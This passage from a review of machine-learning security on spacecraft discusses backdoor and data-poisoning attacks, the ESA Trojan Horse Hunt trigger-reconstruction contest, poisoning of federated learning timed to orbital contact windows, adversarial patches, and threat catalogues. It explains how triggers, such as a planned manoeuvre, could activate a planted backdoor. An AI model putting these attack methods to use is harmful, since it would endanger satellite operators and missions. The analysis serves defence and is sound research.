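| Compression | The converted file | Engineers may have tested only the original |
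| Upload | The file, before anyone signs it | The signature then vouches for the corrupted file |
| Retraining | New data and labels | Engineers expect new data to look different |

Training in orbit gives intruders on the ground fewer chances to corrupt a model, but it also means nobody can inspect the finished model before it runs. Thummala and colleagues note that flight-software developers may not be able to inspect a purchased model either, because suppliers often don't provide the source code or explain how they trained it.

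### Rare data and frequent retraining

A backdoor can work even if the attacker controls only a small part of the training data. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) planted one in a model that identifies how radio signals encode data. With 5% of the training data altered, the trigger worked about 95% of the time, and accuracy on normal signals stayed within about 2% of the clean model's. Two older methods had to alter 12% and 15% of the data to reach the same success rate.

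Attackers may need to poison even less data if they also control the training software. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes a compromised software component that strengthens the effect of poisoned examples, so that a backdoor works when almost none of the data is poisoned. Checking the data alone would probably miss such an attack. Neither experiment involved spacecraft, but space projects often have little training data. Edge Node Lite learned to find the Moon from 40 labelled images, so poisoning 5% of them would take only two images.

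Scarce data also makes testing less reliable. Suppose a test set contains ten images of oil spills, and an unpoisoned model misses 20% of spills on average. If poisoning doubles that rate, the model will miss about four of the ten. But the unpoisoned model would miss four or more about 12% of the time by chance, so four misses would be weak evidence of poisoning. With 1,000 test images, the difference between 200 and 400 misses would be obvious. A backdoor is even harder to find, because a test without the trigger may show no change.

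Frequent retraining gives attackers more opportunities. If poisoned data had a 2% chance of getting past the checks at each monthly update, the chance of this happening at least once in five years would be about 70%. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2025) add in *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* that harmless changes can look like poisoning. A new command sequence or mission phase may also put an unfamiliar pattern into the data. If a model reacts strongly to some pattern, an inspector therefore has to know what the pattern looks like before deciding whether someone planted it.

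### The Trojan Horse Hunt

ESA, the Polish company KP Labs and Warsaw University of Technology turned this problem into a public competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. It ran from 29 May to 29 August 2025 and attracted 217 teams. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) analyse the results in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*.

The organisers took 14 years of real telemetry from one ESA mission and kept three channels, with one value every ten minutes. They trained a forecasting network called N-HiTS to read 400 time steps, or nearly three days, and predict the next 400. Then they made 45 altered copies of this network. For each copy, they took a stretch of one-thirtieth of the data, about five and a half months, and added the same short pattern to it at regular intervals. They then continued training the clean network on this stretch and on an equally long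 clean one.

The resulting model forecast normally until the pattern appeared in its input, and then predicted that the pattern would occur again. If *X* is ordinary telemetry, *T* the trigger, *f*_c the clean model and *f*_p the poisoned one, then

f_p(X) ≈ f_c(X), but f_p(X + T) ≈ f_c(X) + T

One of the 45 was a decoy that the organisers had trained further on clean data only, so there were really 44 hidden triggers.

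The teams had to reconstruct each trigger as 225 numbers, 75 time steps in each of three channels. They received the clean data, the clean model and the 45 altered models, but not the poisoned data. They also knew the trigger's length and that the model would repeat it. The error for each trigger was

E = average of min(|true value − reconstructed value| / R, 1)

where *R* is the trigger's range, measured so that it always includes zero. For example, if a wave runs from −0.05 to 0.05, its range is 0.1, and a reconstructed value of 0.03 where the true one is 0.05 counts as an error of 0.2. A perfect answer scores 0. Answering zero everywhere scored only 0.173, because most triggers left at least one channel unchanged.

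The final ranking used 30 of the models:

| Entry | Average error | Running time for all 45 models |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0.173 | – |
| Organisers' example method | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| Michael Higgins 212 (11th) | 0.095 | 7 hours 9 minutes |
| Shotte (3rd) | 0.057 | Not published |
| ESA Sports (2nd) | 0.051 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| AmbrosM (1st) | 0.044 | 13 hours 7 minutes |

The winner, AmbrosM, first tried 35 simple shapes, such as steps and waves, at several positions in the telemetry. The program made small changes to the most promising shape and refined it with gradient descent, looking for a pattern that the model both reacted to strongly and reproduced accurately. The next step used the model's own response. For a candidate trigger δ, the program calculated

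G(δ) = f_p(X + δ) − f_p(X)

which is the change that the candidate causes in the forecast. If δ is the true trigger, the response is also the trigger. If δ is only close, the response may be closer, so the program used it as the next candidate and repeated the calculation. Finally, it set channels with very weak patterns to zero.

ESA Sports started with 100 candidates and improved them over 50 generations by combining and randomly altering the best ones. It used gradient descent to speed up the search. All the leading methods that Kotowski and colleagues could examine searched for inputs that produced a suspicious output. None compared the weights of the clean and poisoned models, although the teams had both models.

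### What the teams missed

Each trigger was reconstructed by at least one team. Even for the hardest one, a square wave in two channels, the best reconstruction had an error of 0.043. But Shotte failed to reconstruct one trigger at all and badly underestimated the size of the square wave. ESA Sports had trouble with a rapid random pattern, mainly because its program smoothed the results. The 11th-placed method missed four triggers completely. An operator relying on any one of these programs could therefore have approved a model with a backdoor.

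The competition also provides little evidence about false alarms. Nearly all the models the teams examined had triggers, whereas an operator would presumably be checking updates that were nearly all clean. One decoy is too few to estimate how often a method would find a trigger that isn't there. ESA Sports entered zeros for the decoy by hand after its program repeatedly failed to converge on an answer.

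The competition also doesn't show how little poisoned data an attack needs. The altered stretch was one-thirtieth of the full record but half of the data used for the extra training, and the organisers discarded some triggers that didn't work well. Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that the triggers were fairly simple and that the best methods would scale poorly if inspectors didn't know a trigger's length or how the model would respond to it, information a real attacker wouldn't provide.

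### From ground forecasts to onboard models

The competition's models are meant for mission control. N-HiTS is a candidate for use at ESA's operations centre, where a false forecast would first mislead a person. Kotowski and colleagues warn that in the worst case a backdoor could repeatedly send a spacecraft into safe mode. They did not simulate this, and it would happen only if operators or software acted on the forecasts.

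Engineers could run the same search on an onboard model before upload, when they have the file and a fast computer. The organisers' example method was adapted from one for image classifiers, but images make the search much larger. A trigger of 64 by 64 pixels in the seven colour bands of Φ-Sat-2 has 28,672 values, about 127 times as many as a trigger in the competition.

Models trained in orbit are harder to check. The competition's network has 12.7 million parameters, or about 51 megabytes at four bytes each. A satellite that can return one megabyte a day would take about seven weeks to send it down. The satellite could run a trigger search itself, but that would leave less power for the mission.

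Telemetry offers attackers one advantage that images usually don't, because the spacecraft can produce the trigger itself. If an attacker knows what a planned manoeuvre looks like in the data, they can train the model to react to that pattern. The operators will then set off the backdoor when they command the manoeuvre, so the attacker doesn't need to paint a roof or send a signal. By the data-centre test, the poisoning method is general-purpose, but the trigger is tailored to the spacecraft.

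### Learning across a constellation

In federated learning, each satellite trains its own copy of the model on its own images. A coordinator usually combines their changes into a new model, sends it back to the satellites and starts another round. The satellites don't have to send raw images, but each one can influence the model they all use.

The simplest way to combine the changes is to average them. Suppose three satellites send changes of 2, 3 and 4 for the same weight, which average 3. If an attacker uses a fourth satellite to send 103, the average rises to 28. The median, which is the middle value or the midpoint of the two middle ones, rises only from 3 to 3.5. *FedRAD* (2021) gives a larger example, in which four of ten participants send values about 1,000 too high. The average rises from 3 to 403, while the median stays at 3.

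*FractalNet-Based Heterogeneous Federated Learning for Orbital Edge Intelligence in Satellite Mega-Constellations* (Puppala, Sinha and Sinha, 2026) tested a related defence in a simulated constellation of 540 satellites learning to detect wildfires in synthetic images. The system discards the most extreme values for each layer of the network before averaging. Attacks succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 41% for ordinary averaging. The two systems also differed in which satellites trained which layers, so the filtering may not explain the whole improvement.

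These methods work best when honest satellites propose similar changes, but the changes will often differ because the satellites see different latitudes, weather and times of day, and their cameras differ slightly. Suppose four satellites over forest propose changes of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and one over fresh snow proposes 3. The median is 0.2, so the model learns almost nothing about snow. An attacker could also propose 3, and a filter that looks for outliers might reject the fifth satellite as malicious, although it has the only useful information about a new season.

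Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, compared eight ways of combining updates that are designed to withstand "Byzantine" participants, which may send anything because of a fault or an attack. All eight did much worse when the participants' data differed, and some failed even with no attacker present. In the *FedRAD* experiments, plain averaging still performed well on uneven data when there were no attackers, while two defences learned more slowly and blocked some honest participants. *SpectralKrum* (2025) explains that differences between honest updates may already come close to the threshold for suspicion, which leaves little room to set a stricter one. An attacker can also keep each false update within the normal spread and let the effects add up over many rounds.

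Grouping similar satellites should help. In *A Sharded Blockchain-Based Secure Federated Learning Framework for LEO Satellite Networks*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2024) group satellites by position and data, so that each update is compared with others from similar scenes. They tested this on 200 simulated satellites, but with images of handwritten digits, so the results give little evidence about differences such as those between forest and snow. Longer training rounds might also help, because many satellites eventually pass over most of the Earth.

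### When few satellites take part

Rounds with few participants are also vulnerable, because a median of three updates fails if two are malicious, even if nearly all the other satellites are honest. Maric and Abbas (2026) simulated 200 participants, 15% of them malicious, in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*. When each participant had a 2% chance of joining a round, malicious participants made up at least a third of the group in over 21% of rounds.

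A limit of one third is cautious, because a median can tolerate almost half of the participants being malicious. If three participants joined each round at random, two or more would be malicious about 6% of the time, and training may take hundreds of rounds, so this would probably happen repeatedly. In the simulation, the trained model's error levelled off at around 0.01 with 3% participation and at less than 0.001 with 30%.

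Maric and Abbas tried ignoring any round with fewer than eight updates. This stopped the poisoning but slowed the training. Saving updates until eight had arrived gave similar protection and avoided most of the delay. A constellation would have to limit how long it kept updates, because an old one may no longer fit the current model.

The simulated participants joined at random, but satellites follow predictable orbits. An attacker who controls a few satellites could work out when the fewest uncompromised ones will be in contact and send false updates only then. The operator can make the same prediction and require more updates before changing the model. Outsiders can't calculate days ahead when phones and drones will lose their connections, so this attack is arguably more specific to spacecraft than most. No one appears to have tested it on a real constellation.

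Wang notes that combining the updates at a ground station makes central checking easier but requires waiting for contact windows. If a leading satellite combines the updates for its neighbours instead, an attacker who controls it can replace the result for the whole group. Some systems use encryption to hide each satellite's update from the coordinator and protect private data, but this also hides false updates, and calculating a median of hidden values takes more complicated cryptography.

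### Shared code and shared data

Many missions use the same software and training images, so one successful attack can work against many of them. Thummala and colleagues cite earlier work in which two of them found a way to run ransomware on spacecraft that use NASA's core Flight System (cFS), though other protections could stop it. They expect the risk to grow as NASA publishes trained models and applications for cFS.

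A flaw in shared software such as cFS might let an intruder reach several spacecraft, but it wouldn't make their models misread an image. Shared training data can make different models fail on the same image, even if the spacecraft run unrelated software. Attackers can practise on a public model or train a substitute on public data. How well this works varies, as the experiments with ship-detection patches showed.

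The main argument for openness is that defenders can also read the cFS source code, report flaws and check repairs, and one repair can protect every mission that installs it. Thummala and colleagues discuss the danger of shared code but not this benefit. Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it carefully, and operators may be slow to change software on a working spacecraft. But keeping code closed doesn't prevent shared flaws. The vulnerable radio modules that Planta and colleagues found on dozens of missions were commercial products.

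Reading the code would not reveal a backdoor in a model's weights, so models need a different kind of inspection. The Trojan Horse Hunt contest is a small example of how publishing models can help. Before it began, the organisers had only their own example method, which did little better than answering zero. During the contest, one participant shared a working method that several teams reused, and the best teams cut that method's error roughly in half. Publishing a model for inspection before it flies therefore seems worthwhile for a science mission, though a military operator would have more to lose from giving attackers a copy.

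Thummala and colleagues advise against using open-source models straight from the internet, which is sensible if they mean that teams should test the models first. Avoiding these models altogether would leave small teams to buy models they can't inspect or train their own on the same public images.

### Signing, testing and staged release

A digital signature lets a satellite check that a model file is authentic and wasn't altered during upload. If the satellite rechecks the file in storage, it can also detect later tampering, such as an attacker flipping chosen bits. The signature can't show that the training data was sound, so operators also need signed records of the data, software and starting model used for each version. If a public dataset later turns out to be poisoned, operators can use those records to identify the affected satellites.

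Federated updates need similar labels. Puppala and colleagues propose a system in which each update carries a version number and hashes of its layers, so the coordinator can reject damaged files and resent old updates. This doesn't stop a hacked satellite from signing a false update.

Before an upload, engineers can run the old and new models on the same recent images and look at every case where the models disagree. This makes better use of rare data than comparing two accuracy figures, because a person can check whether the disagreements are concentrated in one port or one type of ship. The test has to use the compressed version of the new model that will run on the spacecraft. It would miss a backdoor if none of the images contained the trigger, so a trigger search is also useful.

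Wang recommends releasing an update to a few satellites first and watching their telemetry. Suppose an operator tries a new model on five satellites out of 100, and the trigger is a routine event that each satellite encounters about once a month. A one-week trial has about a 69% chance of including the event, and a one-month trial more than 99%. If the attacker controls the trigger, they can wait until all 100 satellites have the model. Staged release is therefore better at catching accidents and clumsy poisoning than at catching a patient attacker. The operator could keep comparing the two versions after the trial by leaving a few satellites on the old one.

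When something goes wrong, the satellite can return to an earlier model. Ten versions of a 2.1-megabyte cloud filter take up 21 megabytes, and keeping them on board avoids a slow upload. But operators may not know which version to trust. If someone poisoned the March update and the operators notice in September, the August model is probably no better, because each retraining started from the previous model. Operators need at least one older version that they trained from checked data and never updated automatically.

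That version may perform worse than it once did because the camera has aged and the seasons have changed. For a cloud filter, the operator could accept more mistakes for a few weeks or switch the filter off and send down fewer, unsorted images. A model that controls pointing or navigation needs a fallback that the operator has tested with the sensors in their current condition.

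## Whether general-purpose attacks and threat models fall short

The argument for treating spacecraft as a special case contains two claims, which need different evidence. The first is that attacks developed elsewhere fail or do less harm on spacecraft. The second is that threat models written for other systems omit attacks to which spacecraft are especially exposed. A threat model describes who might attack a system, by what route and for what purpose. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, an ordinary attack might work as well on a satellite as elsewhere, even though the engineers' threat model left out the route it used.

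### Why an ordinary attack might fail

The first claim assumes that an attacker can rarely query an onboard model, can't set exact pixel values, has to produce an effect that survives the camera and image processing, and has to change a decision that matters to the mission.

Many black-box attacks work by trial and error, but an attacker gets few trials against a satellite. Suppose an attack needs 5,000 attempts and the satellite photographs the attacker's site once a day. The attack would take almost 14 years, and the attacker would have to repaint the site each time and somehow find out what the model had decided. Operators can make this harder by withholding the model's confidence scores. *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis* cites experiments in which copying a model took up to 100 times as many queries without those scores.

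Attackers can often do without queries, though, by practising on a substitute. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much effectiveness they lose. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method:

| What the attacker knew | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
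|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the network's structure | 10% |
| The structure only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Accuracy was 73% without an attack, so even the least informed attacker did most of the possible damage. This was a simple network, and the team altered the image files directly, so the figures don't predict what would happen to a satellite. But substitute models also worked well in the beam-hopping simulation and, less reliably, in the tests of ship-detection patches. Attackers have good material to practise on, including the published design of the cloud filter on Φ-Sat-1. The first premise is mostly true, but it protects a model less than it seems to.

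An operator who fears a leak could train several models and switch to a new one when necessary. Zhang and colleagues found that this generally did more harm than good, because splitting the training data made each model weaker and easier to attack. Space missions with little data would probably suffer most.

The second premise rules out attacks that need control of individual pixels, such as the fast gradient sign method, but only for someone on the ground without access to the data. An intruder on the payload computer could still set exact pixels, as the team that attacked OPS-SAT showed. General-purpose research has also produced attacks that don't need this control, such as adversarial patches, which Zhang and colleagues trace back to 2017.

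The third premise has better support. A pattern made for a car roof loses nearly all its detail in a satellite image, however much the attacker knows about the model. The usual solution is a general method: make the pattern larger and optimise it over the changes it is likely to undergo. Processing can even help an attacker. Weber and Franke describe attacks on the software that shrinks images before they reach a network, in which a picture of sheep becomes a picture of a wolf when shrunk. However, these attacks require control of the original pixels, which people on the ground lack under the second premise.

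As for the fourth premise, a model can make many errors without affecting a mission. General-purpose attacks barely changed the overall performance of Zheng and colleagues' simulated beam scheduler, and five altered images rarely spoiled a simulated approach to another spacecraft. But some models act directly on their own output, as a cloud filter does when it deletes an image. Obvious errors are also enough for an attacker who only wants to cause an abort.

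The premises are therefore good reasons to doubt that someone could copy a laboratory attack and use it unchanged, but much weaker reasons to think that spacecraft need new kinds of attack. In the cloud-detector study, Du and colleagues used a standard gradient method and tailored the paint colours, the spectral bands and the choice of a filter that discards images.

### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published a direct comparison of a general-purpose attack and a tailored one on the same flight-like system. Thummala and colleagues used flight software but tried only random noise and a changed learning rate. Zheng and colleagues tested general-purpose attacks on one beam scheduler, while Aviv and colleagues tested a tailored attack on another.

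The cloud-detector study came closest to a fair comparison, because it tested patterns with and without a restriction to real paints on the same network. The unrestricted pattern did somewhat better, but the test was digital, so it didn't matter that some of its colours might not exist as paint. A fair comparison would have to photograph physical versions of both patterns with a real camera.

A laboratory could do this without a satellite, but would need a flight computer, a camera with the right bands and printed scenes at a suitable scale. Both attackers should have the same information about the model, the same area to cover and the same number of attempts. The experimenters should also test a plain white patch and a random pattern, and count wrongly deleted images as well as changes in the model's confidence. If the tailored pattern did no better than the white patch, an attacker would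 have little reason to optimise a pattern.

### A risk score for satellites

Specialists often think that general threat models are not enough for space. In *Guardians of the Galaxy*, Falco, Fischer and Slay report on a March 2025 seminar of 40 people from 11 countries and explain why they consider space cybersecurity distinct from security on the ground. This is informed opinion, not a test, and Falco also co-wrote the paper that predicted "bespoke" attacks.

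Shigol and colleagues tried to put numbers on the difference. The general scoring method they adapted, called FRAME, works in four steps:

1. A language model questions the system's owner about how the model is deployed.
2. FRAME uses the answers to work out which attacks are feasible and what harm they could do.
3. It estimates each attack's chance of success from published experiments.
4. It combines these estimates into a risk score and ranks the attacks.

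The team added research on satellites to FRAME's data and set the accessibility weights as follows, with higher numbers meaning an easier target:

| Factor | Weights |
|---|---|
| Where the model runs | User equipment 1.0, ground systems 0.7, payload 0.4, bus 0.1 |
| Orbit | Low 1.0, medium 0.8, geostationary 0.7 |
| Operator | Private or research 0.8, commercial 0.5, government 0.2 |

User equipment gets the highest weight because outsiders can reach its interfaces. The weights are the team's estimates, so a weight of 0.1 doesn't mean that one attack in ten succeeds. Some categories also overlap. A start-up that sells images could count as private or commercial, and the choice changes its weight from 0.8 to 0.5.

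Shigol and colleagues then scored five uses of machine learning, each taken from a published study. These are the average scores for attacks on integrity, which try to make a model give wrong outputs:

| Use | Where the model runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding jammers | On board | 6.97 |
| Forming radio beams | On board | 9.03 |
| Allocating frequencies | On board in the text, on the ground in the chart | 8.93 |
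| Detecting radio interference | On the ground | 8.34 |
| Monitoring satellite health | Not stated | 7.23 |

The highest-ranked recurring attack was a form of poisoning, which appeared among the top five for four of the uses and scored 8.42 on average. A form of evasion appeared for two uses and averaged 7.99.

These scores don't fit the study's conclusions well. The two uses it calls especially vulnerable, anti-jamming control and fault detection from telemetry, have the lowest scores in the table. The study's chart of which threats matter for which uses gives adversarial examples and backdoors little or no relevance to beam hopping, yet the two uses from that family, forming beams and allocating frequencies, have the highest integrity scores.

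Both recurring attacks are also "interactive", meaning that the attacker repeatedly tries inputs and observes the model's decisions, which is rarely possible with a satellite. Shigol and colleagues recognise that FRAME normally assumes continuous access to the model, but none of their three weights measures how often an attacker could query it. The method may therefore overrate the attacks that are hardest to carry out against a spacecraft.

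To check the weights, the team rescored the attacks with the weight for geostationary orbit lowered to 0.4 in one version and raised to 0.9 in another. Attacks on integrity ranked highest both times. This result offers limited reassurance, because a weight that affects every attack on a satellite equally can't change their order. For example, if poisoning scores 8 and model extraction scores 6 for the same satellite, a new orbit weight that halves both scores still leaves poisoning first, at 4 to 3. A better check would vary the estimates that differ between attacks, such as how easily someone could poison the data or query the model.

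Shigol and colleagues write that the frequent appearance of poisoning and evasion in their results "demonstrates that adversarial manipulation is not a theoretical threat". But the scores, such as 8.42, depend on earlier judgements about which attacks are feasible and are not measured success rates, so they can't prove that the attacks are feasible.

The study is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a mission. Its evidence for the second claim would be stronger if the team had also published scores from the unmodified FRAME for the same five uses. If the rankings had matched, the satellite weights would have added little. Shigol and colleagues propose calibrating the weights with surveys of experts and testing defences on real hardware.

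### What the catalogues and standards cover

In 2024, Thummala and colleagues criticised SPARTA, the best-known catalogue, for treating adversarial machine learning only as a way to hide an intrusion and for not separating training on the ground from training on board. SPARTA has changed since then, and the first criticism was not quite right even at the time. Weber and Franke found that year that SPARTA had entries on both poisoned training data and false sensor data. They found no AI-specific techniques in ESA's SPACE-SHIELD or in MITRE's ATT&CK, a general catalogue of cyberattacks.

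The Aerospace Corporation earlier described poisoning in terms that would fit almost any machine-learning system. Its *Modify On-Board Values* (2022), SPARTA's main entry on poisoning, was last revised on 11 March 2026 and now covers onboard classification, compression and guidance. The entry explains that operators may upload a poisoned model as a routine update. A trigger in images, telemetry or radio signals can then turn the model's behaviour into "an execution mechanism keyed by data rather than code".

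Some of the 2024 criticism still applies. The revised entry doesn't treat training in orbit as a separate case, and its main countermeasure, which involves checking data for anomalies and keeping trusted copies, isn't specific to spacecraft. But the same page recommends one measure designed for spacecraft, a "cyber-safe mode" for recovering from an attack.

*Spoofing* (2022), the Aerospace Corporation's entry on false sensor data, warns that small, steady errors can mislead a navigation filter and that sudden ones can trigger fault responses. It lists methods including electrical interference, bright light and forged data packets, but not painting something on the ground. SPARTA's guidance on memory faults says an attacker might corrupt flight software, configuration data and security-critical parameters, but doesn't mention a model's weights.

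*Poison Training Data*, an entry in MITRE's general catalogue, covers poisoned data, altered labels and backdoor triggers. An engineer who used it without the space version would know about the attack but might not think to check simulated scenes, old telemetry or the upload process, or realise that a planned manoeuvre could serve as the trigger. On this evidence, general threat models mostly include the right attacks but leave engineers to work out how those attacks could reach a spacecraft and what the consequences would be.

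The Aerospace Corporation has taken a similar view of ground systems. Its *Ground Segment Cyber Defenses*, part of SPARTA 4.0, divides ground operations into six areas and uses ATT&CK to identify threats to each, so it adapts a general threat catalogue to space operations rather than replacing it.

ESA's catalogue of AI security risks is closer to a general list. Its public summary, *Graphical Introduction to AI Security Risks for Space Applications* (2025), describes nine common risks and links them to existing standards. ESA also recommends the summary for aviation, medicine and finance. KP Labs' *PINEBERRY* (2025), an account by the company that led the project's technical work, mentions data poisoning, prompt injection (hiding instructions in a model's input) and relying too heavily on AI. The full catalogue may contain more about spacecraft, but only registered users from ESA member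 states can access it.

European guidance on building machine learning for space deals mainly with accidental failures. ECSS, a body through which ESA, national agencies and industry agree on standards, published its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) to help engineers make models reliable. The handbook recommends a "safety cage", software that runs alongside the model and keeps the system out of dangerous states. This also helps against attacks, as do the fixed rules that abort a bad approach to another spacecraft. The handbook is not a binding standard and excludes Category A software, the most critical class. According to ECSS, space agencies had no finished standards for AI engineering, and each project had to set its own.

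Reliability tests may not reveal an attack. As a rule of thumb, the handbook suggests aiming for an F1 score above 0.9 and rejecting models below 0.8. The F1 score combines false and missed detections into a number between 0 and 1. A backdoored model can easily pass this test. The handbook does list the EU cybersecurity agency's guide to securing machine learning among its references.

The frameworks also rank attacks differently. For the most critical spacecraft, SPARTA gives a risk score of 21 to false sensor data, 18 to poisoning a detector to hide an intrusion (*On-Board Values Obfuscation*, 2022), and 14 to other poisoning of training data. Shigol and colleagues instead rank poisoning above evasion. The categories don't match exactly, and both rankings come from expert judgement that hasn't been tested against real attacks on models. *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space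 Cyber Risks* (Ear, 2025) describes SPARTA's scores as a starting point that operators should adapt to their own missions.

### Cheaper ways to harm a mission

Sceptics could accept the points above and still doubt that many attackers would choose to attack the onboard model. Zhang and colleagues studied attempts to hide objects from US military AI and concluded that adversarial attacks pose less risk than academic research implies. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge, and attackers often have cheaper, more practical and more effective options.

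The history of attacks on space systems supports this view. Ear sorted 108 of them into eight types: denial of service, data corruption or interception, high-powered lasers, jamming, seizure of control, signal hijacking, eavesdropping and spoofing. None requires attacking a machine-learning model. Weber and Franke expect attackers to take the easiest route, which is often to recruit an employee or exploit an honest employee's mistake. An attacker who wants to cut off communications for an hour can use a jammer without studying how a satellite chooses its frequencies.

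Ordinary attacks have drawbacks. Jamming works only while the jammer is transmitting, and the signal may reveal where it is. Breaking into a control centre risks discovery. An adversarial pattern painted on a roof emits no signal and can stay in place for years, but no one has shown that such a pattern can fool a satellite in orbit.

Two of the sceptics' arguments are weaker for spacecraft than for military systems on the ground. Zhang and colleagues expect operators to develop a fix within days or weeks of detecting an attack and to install software updates within hours, but on a satellite with a slow command link, the upload alone can take days.

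They also recommend combining several kinds of sensor. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of fooling a camera and, using separate methods, a 20% chance of fooling a radar and a 20% chance of fooling a radio receiver. If these chances are independent, the attacker fools all three only 2.4% of the time. Combining sensors works when analysts on the ground can compare data from different satellites. It doesn't help if an onboard filter deletes the camera image first, unless the radar or radio data prompts someone to look again.

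These exceptions matter most for missions that depend on one satellite and let its model discard data or control movement. The sceptics are probably right that most operators today should first protect staff accounts, command links and ground networks. Doing so blocks the most common attacks and many of the ways to poison a model or edit its inputs. It doesn't stop someone from painting a roof or sending misleading traffic, but operators can reduce those risks fairly cheaply by checking a sample of rejected images and reserving some radio beams for neglected areas.
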